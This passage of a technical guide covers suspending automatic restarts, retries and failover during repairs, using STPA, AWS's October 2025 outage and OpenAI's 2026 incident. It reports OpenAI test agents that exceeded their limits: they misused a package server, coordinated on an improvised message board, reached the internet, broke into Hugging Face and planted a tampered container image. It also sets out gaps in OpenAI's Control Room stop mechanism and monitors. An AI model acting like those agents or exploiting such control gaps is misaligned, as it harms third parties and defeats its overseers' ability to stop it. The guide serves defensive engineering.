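Layers can also pass a failure up to a loop with more power. At Reflection AI, each program that serves the model checks new weights (the numbers that make up the model) before using them. If repeated checks fail, the program fails, and other software replaces it on a healthy machine. If the rack has too few healthy machines, the scheduler moves the whole group of programs elsewhere. An engineer who blocked the weight transfer to study it could therefore cause work to move between racks. An inventory should record what happens when a loop stops retrying, because the next loop may do more damage than another retry would.

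### Testing a restart command with STPA

Most restarts are useful, so an inventory also needs a way to show when they do harm. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that are unsafe in a given context. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects. STPA suits automatic recovery because it covers accidents in which every component works properly, as when the scheduler restarted a training job while the engineer had saved only one of two files.

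*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, models who controls what, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out how each could happen. In the training example, the loss to prevent is losing a set of good checkpoints, and the hazard is a job that runs on mismatched files.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists people, teams, programs and language-model agents as possible controllers. Here the engineer and the scheduler both control the job. The scheduler receives reports about machines and jobs but not about the engineer's files. A simple diagram of commands and reports makes that gap easy to see.

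For the third step, Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, builds each statement from a controller, a type of action, a command and a context. His example is a computer that gives the shift-to-park command while the vehicle is moving. STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe, and the restart command can go wrong in all of them:

- The scheduler does not restart the job after a machine fails, although nobody is working on it. The cluster stands idle until someone notices.
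- The scheduler restarts the job while only one of the two files is saved. The job may train on wrongly read data.
- The scheduler restarts the job too early, after the engineer has saved both files but before they have removed a damaged checkpoint. The corrected code then continues from bad data.
- The scheduler keeps restarting the job long after the fault has proved permanent, as in the chain of 30 failures.

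The first of these is a reason not to switch off restarts permanently. The other three depend on facts the scheduler does not have.

The last step looks for causes. Thomas (2025), in *Developing STPA Scenarios*, includes among them an incomplete process model (the information a controller has about the thing it controls), late or missing feedback, and conflicting commands from another controller. In this case:

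1. The scheduler's process model has an entry for a free machine and one for a waiting job, but none for a person at work. A hold on the job adds the missing entry.
2. The hold may arrive after the scheduler has already chosen a machine. The engineer must therefore check that no start is under way before opening a file.
3. An agent with orders to keep training alive may submit a new copy of the job, which the hold does not cover. The hold must apply to every controller that can start the work.

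As a further safeguard, the job's own script can check for the hold and exit before reading any data if the hold is in place. The check then applies whichever loop starts the job, as long as that loop runs the script.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a hypothetical coding agent inside an AI company. One unsafe action they identified was issuing the stop command too late, because the decision procedure was slow or a warning sat in a queue. A hold can fail for the same reasons. They also caution that different analysts would probably produce different lists of hazards, and they had no operational data to confirm theirs. STPA is therefore better at finding cases a team has overlooked than at showing that none remain.

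### A full inventory for one agent

Suppose a company has an agent that cleans training data. A scheduled job starts it at 2 a.m. every night. The agent reads raw files, runs cleaning scripts through Slurm and writes the results to a database table. Its harness runs on Kubernetes and uses Temporal to run its steps. Argo CD, with self-heal on, keeps the Kubernetes settings matched to a recorded version. One afternoon, an engineer finds that the agent has swapped the day and month in thousands of dates. Correcting the table by hand will take until the next morning.

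The engineer starts with what needs protection, the table, and lists every account that can write to it. For each account, the engineer finds the program that uses it, then whatever starts that program, and so on until reaching a person, a clock or an outside company. Tracing back from the cleaning script leads to Slurm, then to the agent, its harness, Kubernetes and Argo CD.

The account list also shows two writers that the engineer had forgotten: a nightly job that restores missing rows from a backup, and another team's repair agent that handles failed data imports.

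Next, the engineer searches a month of logs for starts that no person requested, which can reveal undocumented loops. Finally, in a test copy of the system, the engineer stops one program at a time and waits longer than the longest interval in the inventory to see what restarts. If a loop has no fixed limit on how long it waits, the engineer has to trigger it on purpose, for example by freeing a machine for Slurm.

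| Loop | What would set it off during the repair | What it would do | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | A database error | Write the rows again, perhaps with another tool | The harness |
| Harness | A failed model call | Resume the agent just before a write | Kubernetes |
| Temporal | A write that times out because the engineer has locked the table | Repeat the write within 100 seconds | Kubernetes, which runs the programs that carry out the steps |
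| Slurm | A cleaning job that loses its machine | Rerun the script over corrected dates | The agent, by submitting the job again |
| Kubernetes | The engineer stops the harness | Start it again within five minutes | Argo CD, by restoring the number of copies |
| Machine auto-repair | A failed health check | Reboot the machine, which interrupts its jobs | The cloud provider |
| Autoscaler | A growing queue of unfinished writes | Start more copies of the harness | Argo CD |
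| Argo CD | The engineer sets the number of harness copies to zero by hand | Restore the old number within seconds | Kubernetes |
| Timed jobs | The clock reaches 2 a.m. | Start a new cleaning run and restore rows the engineer deleted | Argo CD, if their schedules are in the recorded settings |
| Database client library | A lost reply | Send the same write twice | Whichever program uses the library |
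| Repair agent | Several failed imports | Edit the script or reverse the engineer's corrections | Its own harness |

The last column shows why stopping programs one after another would fail. Argo CD runs on Kubernetes, so if the engineer stops Argo CD, Kubernetes starts it again, and Argo CD then restores the settings that make Kubernetes run the harness. To keep the harness stopped, someone has to change the recorded settings or switch off self-heal. The engineer may not have permission to do either, so the inventory needs the name of someone who does and can be reached that evening.

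The nightly restore job is easy to miss because it runs independently of the agent. If the engineer deletes incorrect rows in the evening and plans to insert correct ones in the morning, the job will restore the incorrect ones at 2 a.m., even if the agent is completely stopped.

An inventory also goes out of date. During Reflection AI's training run, an expired credential caused a crash, and its engineers added retries with backoff while the run was still going. A list made at launch would not have included those retries, so the engineer should repeat at least the account check and the log search before each major repair.

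## Choosing what to suspend and what to leave running

The inventory for the data-cleaning agent lists eleven loops that could interfere with the repair. Suspending all of them across the cluster would protect the corrected dates, but it would also stop other teams' jobs from recovering from faults, so the engineer has to choose which ones to suspend. The engineer also has to decide what happens to any work the agent has in progress when maintenance begins.

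### Four ways to handle work in progress

Suppose the agent is swapping days and months in the rows it cleans, and has written 4,000 of 10,000 when the engineer steps in. Letting it finish would be wrong, because every further row adds to the repair. It would leave a complete batch that matches the records, so nobody would have to work out later how much took effect. That usually makes finishing the right choice for a short action that is harmless in itself and awkward to interrupt, such as a payment or a database upgrade.

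The engineer can instead stop the agent at the next safe point, a place between two actions where the work can later continue without losing or repeating anything. If the agent records its progress after every 500 rows, it might stop at 4,500. The batch is then incomplete, but the engineer knows which rows it contains. This is the best choice for most long tasks if the developers wrote the code to check for stop requests. According to Temporal's *Activity Execution*, a step may accept a cancellation request or ignore it, so whoever sends one still has to check what happened.

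Freezing suspends the program at whatever point it has reached and keeps its memory intact. Investigators may need that memory, which stopping the program would erase. But a frozen program keeps its database locks, which can block the engineer's corrections. It also fails its health checks, so the engineer must suspend those checks before freezing it. When the program resumes, it continues from what it read before the repair and may write an old date over a corrected one. Inspecting a frozen program and then killing it is often safer than letting it continue.

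Killing a program ends it at once, without clean-up. It can leave a half-finished batch, a temporary file or an unreleased lock. A database can usually undo an unfinished group of changes, but it can't recall an email or a payment. Killing is right when the action does damage faster than people could clean up after a sudden stop, for example if the agent is deleting rows.

A command that appears to kill a program may only mark it as closed. Temporal has a Terminate command for Activities that run on their own, outside a larger workflow. According to Temporal, the command closes the Activity immediately, but the request reaches running code only through the code's heartbeat, a message it sends at intervals to show that it is still working. Code that sends no heartbeats can keep writing to a database after Temporal shows the Activity as closed. To be certain that the writes have stopped, the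 engineer has to kill the process on its machine or revoke its database access.

### Idempotence and the half-completed payment

Interruptions are hardest to repair when the interrupted action affects something outside the system. Temporal's *Activity Definition* gives the example of a step that charges a customer. The worker (the program that runs the step) charges the customer but crashes just before reporting it. Temporal has no record of a completed charge, so it retries the step and the customer pays twice. An engineer who kills the worker at that moment causes the same double charge. Temporal reports no error because it recorded one failed attempt followed by a successful one.

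If the charge is idempotent, retrying it has no further effect. Developers usually achieve this by sending a unique identifier, called an idempotency key, with the request. This works only if the payment service checks the key against its records and ignores requests it has already handled. Temporal suggests combining the workflow's current run ID with the Activity ID to make the key, since neither changes between retries.

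This choice of key can fail during a repair. Temporal's *Durable Digest* (2026) recommends pausing a broken workflow, fixing the cause and then resetting the workflow instead of terminating it. A reset ends the current run and starts a new one from an earlier point. If that point comes before the payment, the payment step runs again under a new run ID, and the payment service receives a new key. A key based on something that stays the same across runs, such as an invoice number, avoids this. Some services also discard old keys after a while, so a retry delayed by a long repair may count as a new payment.

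Retries repeat more work when steps are large. If one step reads a database, calls another service and writes a file, a retry after the file write fails repeats all three actions. Splitting the step into three means that only the failed action repeats, and it gives engineers more safe points at which to stop, but it makes the workflow history longer. Mistral, a French AI company, warns that its workflow platform may retry a step whose side effects have already partly taken place.

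Some actions can't be made idempotent, so developers have to choose between risking a duplicate and risking that the action never happens. Temporal runs a step at least once by default. Temporal's *What is idempotency?* explains that limiting a step to one attempt guarantees that it runs at most once, but it may never run. AWS offers a similar setting that raises an error after an interruption instead of running the step again. This setting covers only a single attempt, so developers must also turn off retries. For payments, running at most once is usually better, because a person can send a missing payment later, while a duplicate has to be recovered from the recipient.

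Before restarting an interrupted payment step, the engineer should look for the payment in the payment service's own records. If it is there, the engineer marks the step as done. If the records are unclear, the step should stay on hold.

### Pausing one step or a whole workflow in Temporal

In Temporal, an agent's whole run is a workflow, and its model and tool calls are usually Activities. An operator can pause a single Activity or the entire workflow, but only pausing an Activity can interrupt code that is already running.

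Pausing an Activity stops Temporal from scheduling further attempts at that step. If the current attempt sends heartbeats, Temporal interrupts it at the next one, and the code can release any resources it holds before exiting. An attempt without heartbeats runs to completion, and if it succeeds, the workflow receives the result. The workflow itself keeps running, so an agent that makes several tool calls at once can continue with the others.

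Pausing a workflow stops it from starting new steps or retries. According to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, attempts already under way continue, even if they send heartbeats, and nothing indicates when the last one has ended.

| | Pausing one Activity | Pausing the workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Running attempt | Stops at its next heartbeat, or runs to its end if it sends none | Runs to its end |
| Heartbeats | Carry the request to stop | Continue, but carry no request to stop |
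| Retries | Stop for this Activity | Stop for every Activity in the workflow |
| New steps | Can start | Cannot start |
| Timeouts | Keep running | Keep running |
| Timers | Work as usual | Keep running, but the workflow responds only after the pause |
| Signals (messages sent to the workflow) | The workflow handles them as usual | Temporal stores them until the pause ends |
| Queries (requests for the workflow's state) | The workflow answers | Temporal rejects them |
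| Trace of the pause | Disappears when the Activity or workflow ends | Stays in the workflow's history, with a name and a reason |

To stop an agent quickly, an operator can pause both the workflow and its running Activities. Pausing the workflow first keeps new steps from starting while the operator pauses each Activity. Temporal requires a separate command to pause each Activity, although a single command can unpause many.

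A paused Activity can still time out, because it may have a deadline that covers all its attempts and keeps running during the pause. If the deadline passes, the workflow receives a failure and runs whatever its developers wrote for that case, which might be a refund or an attempt by another route. A pause meant to prevent automatic action can therefore trigger it hours later. The operator should extend the deadline at the start of the repair. Pausing the workflow as well delays its response to the failure, but the workflow may have its own deadline, which also keeps running.

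Operators can also end a pause by accident. After fixing a fault, an operator might naturally reset an Activity to clear its count of failed attempts, but the reset also lifts the pause unless they add an option to keep it.

Pausing a workflow in Temporal does not pause any child workflows it has started. If the data-cleaning agent has handed one table to a child, the child keeps writing to it. Schedules also stay active. A paused run still counts as running, so whether a schedule starts another copy at its next set time depends on its rule for overlapping runs. Temporal rejects queries to a paused workflow, so a status page that relies on them stops working, and people investigating the problem have to use Temporal's command for describing a workflow instead.

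Both controls were still previews in late 2026. The August newsletter listed Activity operations as Public Preview and Workflow Pause as Pre-Release, Temporal's stage for features with limited functionality. On Temporal's cloud service, Pre-Release features are available by invitation only. Teams that run their own server need version 1.30.0 or later and must enable a setting. Temporal's *Changelog* (2026) lists no promotion for Workflow Pause up to November 17, 2026, but it doesn't list the August release either. A team should therefore check the status before writing the feature into a procedure.

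### Turning failed retries into a wait for a person

Developers can also build the pause into the workflow, so that nobody has to reach the retry loop in time. Temporal's *Resumable Activity (AKA Pause On Failure)* sets out a pattern for failures that retrying can't fix, such as a transfer to an account number that doesn't exist:

1. The workflow tries the transfer up to three times, in case the fault is temporary. If the account doesn't exist, it skips the remaining attempts.
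2. It then changes its status to "awaiting correction" and waits, without using any processor time.
3. An administrator finds the correct account number and sends it to the workflow as a signal.
4. The workflow tries again with the new number. In the sample code, it gives up if the fifth corrected transfer also fails.
5. Once the transfer succeeds, the workflow waits for the client's approval and then finishes.

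For agents, this is a better default than unlimited retries, because a step that keeps failing stops by itself. However, somebody has to notice that it has stopped. Temporal recommends alerting an operator when the wait begins, and warns that a workflow without a time limit will wait forever if nobody responds.

Anyone who copies the sample for real payments should change it to ask for approval before making the transfer. The code currently asks afterwards, and if the client refuses, it reports a rejection without returning the money. The sample also sends no idempotency key, so if a transfer succeeds but the reply is lost, one of the three attempts can send the money again.

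The pattern doesn't replace a maintenance mode, because it holds only one workflow at one step after a failure. The hold ends as soon as a correction arrives, even if someone is still repairing the database behind the workflow.

### Keeping protective functions on

Recovery functions are meant to restore service, while protective functions limit damage. Monitoring, rate limits, overload protection and safe shutdown are protective, and they should normally stay on during maintenance, when they matter more than usual. With recovery suspended, people need monitoring to find out about new faults, and a rate limit caps the damage from any loop that the inventory missed. Overload protection is still needed because the engineer can't suspend retries from outside customers' programs.

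One way to tell the two kinds apart is to ask whether the function makes the system do more or less. Restarts, failovers and retries make it do more, while rate limits and shutdowns make it do less. The test fails for protective equipment that has to start to work, such as Piper Alpha's fire pumps. If such equipment could injure the people doing the repair, they need a substitute and should switch the equipment off only while they are within its reach.

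Some mechanisms both shut something off and turn it back on. A recloser cuts power to a line when it detects a fault and then restores it, so line crews disable its reclosing and leave its ability to trip. A close equivalent in software is the automatic cutoff, which blocks calls to a failing service. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, part of its guidance for agents, suggests, for example, cutting a service off when half of the calls to it fail within 60 seconds, then testing every 30 seconds whether it has recovered.

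Blocking the calls protects a database under repair. The tests, up to 120 an hour, are a recovery function. If an engineer briefly brings the database up to check something, one of them may succeed, and the agents' full traffic returns in the middle of the repair. There are several ways to deal with this, and the engineer should take the first one that the software allows:

1. Switch off the recovery tests and leave the error threshold active.
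2. Force the cutoff to keep blocking until a person releases it. AWS recommends storing the cutoff's state where every agent can read it, so one change could hold them all, provided that no recovery test can overwrite it.
3. Put another protection in place, such as a network rule that blocks the agents, and then switch off the whole mechanism.

The same approach works for fencing. If a cluster fences a faulty machine by rebooting it, the reboot protects the shared data but also brings the machine back. If administrators can set the cluster to switch the machine off instead, the data stays protected and the machine does not restart.

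Most fallbacks keep the work going when something fails, so the engineer should suspend them along with the retries, even though they can look protective. AWS recommends that an agent switch to another model when its usual one is unavailable, and to another tool when a tool fails. If an engineer tries to stop the data-cleaning agent by cutting off its model, a weaker model may take over and keep writing dates. Blocking one database tool may likewise send the agent to another.

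### What it costs to suspend recovery

AWS argues for automatic recovery in the same guidance: "Manual-only recovery scales poorly and can turn routine degradations into incidents." The guidance cites no measurements, but the record of Meta's Llama 3 training supports the claim. If each of the 416 unexpected stops that needed no significant manual work had waited one extra hour for a person, the job would have lost about a third of its 54 days.

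This is a strong argument against running a large system without automatic recovery, but a weaker one against suspending one job's restarts for three hours while an engineer watches. AWS itself ends its chain of tool fallbacks by escalating to a person. The argument does show that each suspension has a downside, which grows with the number of systems it covers and the time it lasts.

A rough calculation can help an engineer decide whether to suspend restarts during a particular repair. Suppose the engineer needs three hours to rewrite two files that a training job reads whenever it starts. The job costs $2,000 an hour to run and fails five times a day on average, or 0.625 times in three hours. If restarts stay on, a job that fails during the edit restarts with mismatched files. Assume one in five such restarts trains on wrongly read data and wastes six hours, or $12,000, before anyone notices.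 If restarts are off, assume each failure leaves the job idle for one extra hour, which costs $2,000.

Restarts on: 0.625 × 0.2 × $12,000 = $1,500

Restarts off: 0.625 × $2,000 = $1,250

Suspending restarts is slightly better. The number of failures appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect which is larger, and "failures are rare" is not an argument for either choice. The engineer should suspend restarts when

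chance that a restart does harm × cost of that harm > cost of the extra delay

With these figures, the break-even chance is one in six. The repair can also set off false alarms, for example when the engineer stops a process on purpose. These count only against leaving restarts on, because ignoring them leaves no real fault unrepaired.

The answer changes with the circumstances. If the engineer goes home and a failure could go unnoticed for eight hours, the delay would cost $16,000, compared with an expected loss of $2,400 from a bad restart, so restarts should be back on before the engineer leaves. If a bad restart could overwrite the only good checkpoints of a month's training, suspending restarts is clearly better. Teams will seldom know the chance of harm to within a factor of two, so the calculation is most useful when one cost is many times larger than the other. It shouldn't be used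 to decide whether a robot may restart with someone's arm inside it, because a person's safety shouldn't be traded against idle time.

Making recovery harmless, where possible, removes the need to suspend it. In this example, the engineer can edit copies of the two files in a separate folder and then switch the job to that folder in a single operation. A restart at any moment then reads either both old files or both new ones.

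### Manual fallback in industrial systems

In a power station or water plant, an unrepaired fault may endanger the public, but so may a wrong automatic action. On December 3, 2025, agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, advises operators to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control.

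The guidance also recommends that operators set thresholds for returning a plant to non-AI systems, for instance when the quality of the AI's outputs falls too low, but it does not suggest values. Operators should add ways to bypass or replace the AI to their existing safety and incident procedures. They should also agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and keep control of that decision. This last point is easy to overlook when buying equipment with AI built in, but if only the supplier can disable a feature, the plant's own engineers can't suspend it for a repair.

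A plant can therefore suspend its AI and keep running, which gives engineers more time than a complete stop would. During the repair, the threshold should be able to take control away from the AI but not return it. Traditional automation can also start a pump, however, so anyone working on the pump still needs to isolate it.

Manual control works only if staff can still run the process by hand. CISA warns that heavy reliance on AI may cause them to lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It recommends training them to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. A team that has never run the process by hand should first try it in a planned exercise, with the AI ready to take over again, because the AI may not be available during a real repair.

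## Deciding when to suspend recovery and who may order it

The engineer who corrects the data-cleaning agent's dates knows when the repair will start and can suspend recovery beforehand. People responding to an incident get no such notice, and recovery may already be making the problem worse when the first alarm arrives. They must decide with little evidence whether to switch off software that usually works correctly. They can decide faster if their team has agreed in advance what triggers a suspension and who may order it.

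### Four triggers compared

In the simplest case, an engineer suspends recovery just before a planned repair. During an incident, a responder (the person on duty for emergencies) can order a suspension after looking at the evidence. Software can also suspend recovery automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, such as three restarts of one program within ten minutes, or when nobody answers an alarm within a fixed time.

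| Trigger | Delay | False alarms | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned work | None, if the suspension comes first | Rare; leaving the mode on too long is a likelier mistake | The system's owner, who has time to warn other teams |
| Responder's order | Minutes to hours, mostly spent finding out what is wrong | Fewer, because a person checks first | The person on duty, or a manager whose approval they need |
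| Automatic threshold | Seconds | Many if the limit is tight, because the software can't see the circumstances | Whoever set the limit, perhaps months earlier |
| Timeout | Fixed in advance | Every false alarm that nobody answers in time | Whoever set the timeout |

Serious trouble is rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor usually raises false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 jobs a month and five of them need stopping. A monitor that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises about 100 false alarms, so about one alarm in 21 is real. If each alarm pauses a job for an hour and the job then continues, the company loses about 100 job-hours a month to false alarms, which may be acceptable for catching five incidents. If each alarm kills a job that can't resume, the same monitor may be unusable. Fast triggers should therefore set off actions that people can easily reverse.

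A timeout takes effect when nobody is watching, so if it only suspends recovery, the system keeps running with no software or people to repair it. The timeout should therefore also stop the system's work, if that can be done without hurting anyone.

### AWS, October 2025: health checks that removed working machines

On October 19 and 20, 2025, a long outage affected AWS's data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes several automatic functions that caused or prolonged it. One was the health checking of load balancers, which spread incoming requests over many machines.

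A separate subsystem tests the load balancers and the machines behind them, and removes any that fail from service. That morning, it was bringing new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived, so some tests failed although the equipment was healthy. When the next test succeeded, the subsystem put the equipment back. This switching added to the subsystem's load and delayed its tests. The delays triggered automatic failover between availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region. Load balancers that covered several zones lost working capacity, and customers got connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small.

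The errors began at 5:30 a.m. Pacific time on October 20. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52, and engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36. They re-enabled it at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the service that starts new machines recovered.

Detection to suspension: 9:36 − 6:52 = 2 hours 44 minutes

Suspension to re-enabling: 14:09 − 9:36 = 4 hours 33 minutes

Disabling failover let the healthy equipment return to service and ended the connection errors. In hindsight, the engineers should have done it much sooner. AWS does not explain how they spent the 164 minutes, but hesitation would be understandable, because failed health checks usually mean broken machines. If these machines had been broken, disabling failover would have kept sending customer traffic to them.

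Some of the damage happened too quickly for people to make a careful decision. At 7:04, 12 minutes after detection, the failed health checks began triggering terminations of machines used by Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. AWS was still having trouble starting new machines, so parts of Lambda stayed short of capacity until 11:27.

Redshift, a database service, had a similar problem. When its machines' credentials expired, its automation tried to replace the machines, but the replacements couldn't start. The affected databases were stuck mid-replacement and couldn't answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog of unfinished replacements from growing at 6:45 a.m., and staff restored the last databases at 4:05 the next morning. In both services, the automation began replacing machines without making sure that new ones could start.

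AWS plans to fix the load balancer problem by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause failover between zones. The limit works without anyone having to judge whether the checks are right. It keeps most of the capacity in service when they are wrong, but if a large part of a zone has actually failed, some requests will keep going to broken machines until a person steps in.

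A retry loop caused a further delay earlier that night. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its claims on many of them and tried to renew all the claims at once. The attempts took so long that they expired before finishing, and the software queued more. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers tried several other measures first. At 4:14 a.m., 1 hour 49 minutes after the original fault was repaired, they began to limit incoming work and restart selected instances of the management software, which emptied the queues.

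### Why AWS switched off its DNS automation worldwide

The original fault was in the automation for DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. One program regularly wrote plans listing the addresses for DynamoDB, AWS's database service. Three independent copies of a second program applied the plans.

1. One copy ran into unusual delays and kept retrying its updates. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only once, before it started.
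2. Meanwhile, another copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The delayed copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own, because its earlier check was out of date.
4. The clean-up deleted this old plan, which was now the active one, and DynamoDB's regional name no longer led to any address.

The deletion also prevented every copy from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand. They had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., 2 hours 37 minutes after the failure began.

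AWS then disabled both programs worldwide, although the outage had started in one region. AWS doesn't explain why in its summary, but the flaw was in the software's logic, so the same sequence of delays could presumably have caused an outage in any region that used the software. The load-balancer problem, by contrast, depended on conditions in Northern Virginia, and that is the only region where AWS reports disabling failover.

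Switching off the DNS automation also meant losing something AWS calls "crucial" for keeping these records up to date as it adds capacity and as hardware fails. AWS accepted that loss until it could fix the flaw and add protections against incorrect plans. The outage was already over, so AWS could plan the change and weigh the known drawbacks of going without the automation against the defect it had found.

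### OpenAI, June and July 2026: two chances to stop

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Most of the activity came from an internal research model trained to be highly persistent. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, responders had come across the agents' activity twice before the break-in.

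On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were misusing a shared package server, which supplies software to the test environments. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The agents' heavy use made the server unavailable late on July 4. The next day, responders found that the server was compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI started using a rebuilt server on July 6 and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

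The advice of June 27 is easier to understand given that ExploitGym tests hacking. Such an evaluation will naturally set off alarms about hacking, so the responders had a ready explanation for the alert. But the explanation covered only where the activity came from, not whether anyone had allowed it. OpenAI also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know that the agents had improvised a message board on the server, or how significant their communication was. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

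Stopping that one run might not have prevented the break-in. A stop gives people time to investigate, but OpenAI took the server down for several hours on July 5 and resumed the evaluations two days later, before those leaders understood how the agents were cooperating.

### Ten days of shutdowns

A new alert on July 19 led to a much broader response, which took ten days.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
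|---|---|
| July 19 | Received the alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping active ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |
| July 20 | Set ExploitGym to fail whenever anyone launched it, and cut the research environments' network access |
| July 23 | Recorded all workloads using the family of research models as shut down, and locked down the models' weights |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model mainly involved, and of models derived from it |
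| July 29 | Shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use |

The first stops came 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert. The last known version was turned off six days after OpenAI had recorded the whole model family as shut down. An order to stop every copy of a model can miss copies that aren't on the list.

Setting the evaluation to fail at launch blocked automatic restarts. The block stops any launch that goes through the blocked code, whether it comes from a scheduler or from a researcher who has not heard about the incident.

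A restart could also have run code that an agent had chosen. A container packages a program with the files it needs and starts from a stored copy called an image. In July, the package server held an agent-controlled image with the same name as a trusted image. If OpenAI's software had created or restarted a test container using that name, it could have automatically fetched and run the tampered image. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload had fetched or run it.

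Responders should block restarts before stopping the running containers, because recovery software may replace a container that someone kills. They should also check the images before allowing anything to start again, since a container started from a compromised image will be compromised too.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a rule for later alerts. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't determine conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

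In June, responders looked for a reason to stop the evaluation. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to let it continue, and they would probably have had to pause it, because the scanning was real. But the word "false" is still open to interpretation. A tired responder could call an alert false because attacks are normal in a hacking test, and make the same decision as on June 27.

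When OpenAI published the rule on August 18, it required this monitoring for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and for evaluations, when either involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models.

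A person who is asleep or has no signal can't follow a 30-minute rule. OpenAI said in its technical report that it was working on software to terminate evaluations if the people paged did not respond "within a short period of time", but gave no figure. The company also planned to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve their restoration.

### What OpenAI had built by November 2026

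OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Each research job has its own identifier, as Raj explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* (2026). When a job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room denies permission once the job is recorded as terminated. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software reuses recent results for a short time instead of checking again for every request.

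A monitoring model can order a stop on its own, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI therefore has a form of automatic termination, triggered by what the monitor finds. The termination it planned in August would instead be triggered when nobody answers a page, and neither Raj nor The Insider mentions a timer for unanswered pages. The 30-minute rule was already OpenAI's practice in August, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) still places a human response after four layers of automated checks.

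Those layers filter out false alarms before they reach a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the first layer is set to catch as much as possible, even if that produces some false alarms. Later layers use more computing to examine what it flags. It isn't known how many false alarms get through. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published how many jobs it has stopped, how many it stopped by mistake, or any independent test results.

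Control Room also does not stop the rest of the job. According to CIOL, the research process may continue after losing its authorisation, although it gets no more output from the model. A script that an agent has already started could therefore keep deleting files. A job requests its identifier when a researcher starts it, but Raj does not say whether a job restarted by a scheduler keeps the old identifier. If it could get a new one, the restart would undo the stop.

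OpenAI tested its new monitors by replaying the recorded activity of the July incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. If the responders had then used their full 30 minutes and Control Room its full 35 seconds, the agents' output would have ended about an hour after the escape, more than 29 hours before the break-in. Diario TI's *OpenAI* cautions that these monitors were not active during the July evaluations and that nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay.

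In one real case in September, a model reached the internet during training, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models.

People could have taken half an hour to decide what to do in the July incident, but that would have been too long at AWS, where machines began to disappear 12 minutes after detection. A team should therefore estimate how soon recovery, or the work itself, could do serious damage. If that is sooner than a person can answer an alarm and understand it, only an automatic response, triggered at a set threshold, will come in time.

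Missing information also has different consequences in the two companies' systems. If Control Room breaks down, the software running the models refuses every request until it returns. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most advanced models and that OpenAI would extend it to other work within days. At worst, research halts. AWS's load balancers also took things out of service when health checks were late, but this caused an outage for customers. The right default depends on whether people are relying on the system to keep running.

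### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make a stop function compulsory for some AI systems. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include safety components in water or electricity supply and software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

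The article sets no time limit for the halt and does not mention retries or restarts. A narrow reading might let a provider comply with a button that stops the system only until a recovery loop restarts it, although it would be hard to call that state safe. The Act is clearer about authority. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and an operator who has to find a manager before pressing the button probably lacks that authority.

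These duties were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to a Commission proposal issued through the Council of the EU. The 2026 amendments moved them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. *Everything You Need to Know About the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendments did not simplify the human oversight duty. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market, so Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's evaluations even if it had been in force.

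### A written trigger rule

The two cases suggest a rule that a team could adopt before its next incident. The rule's limits are examples, and each team should set its own.

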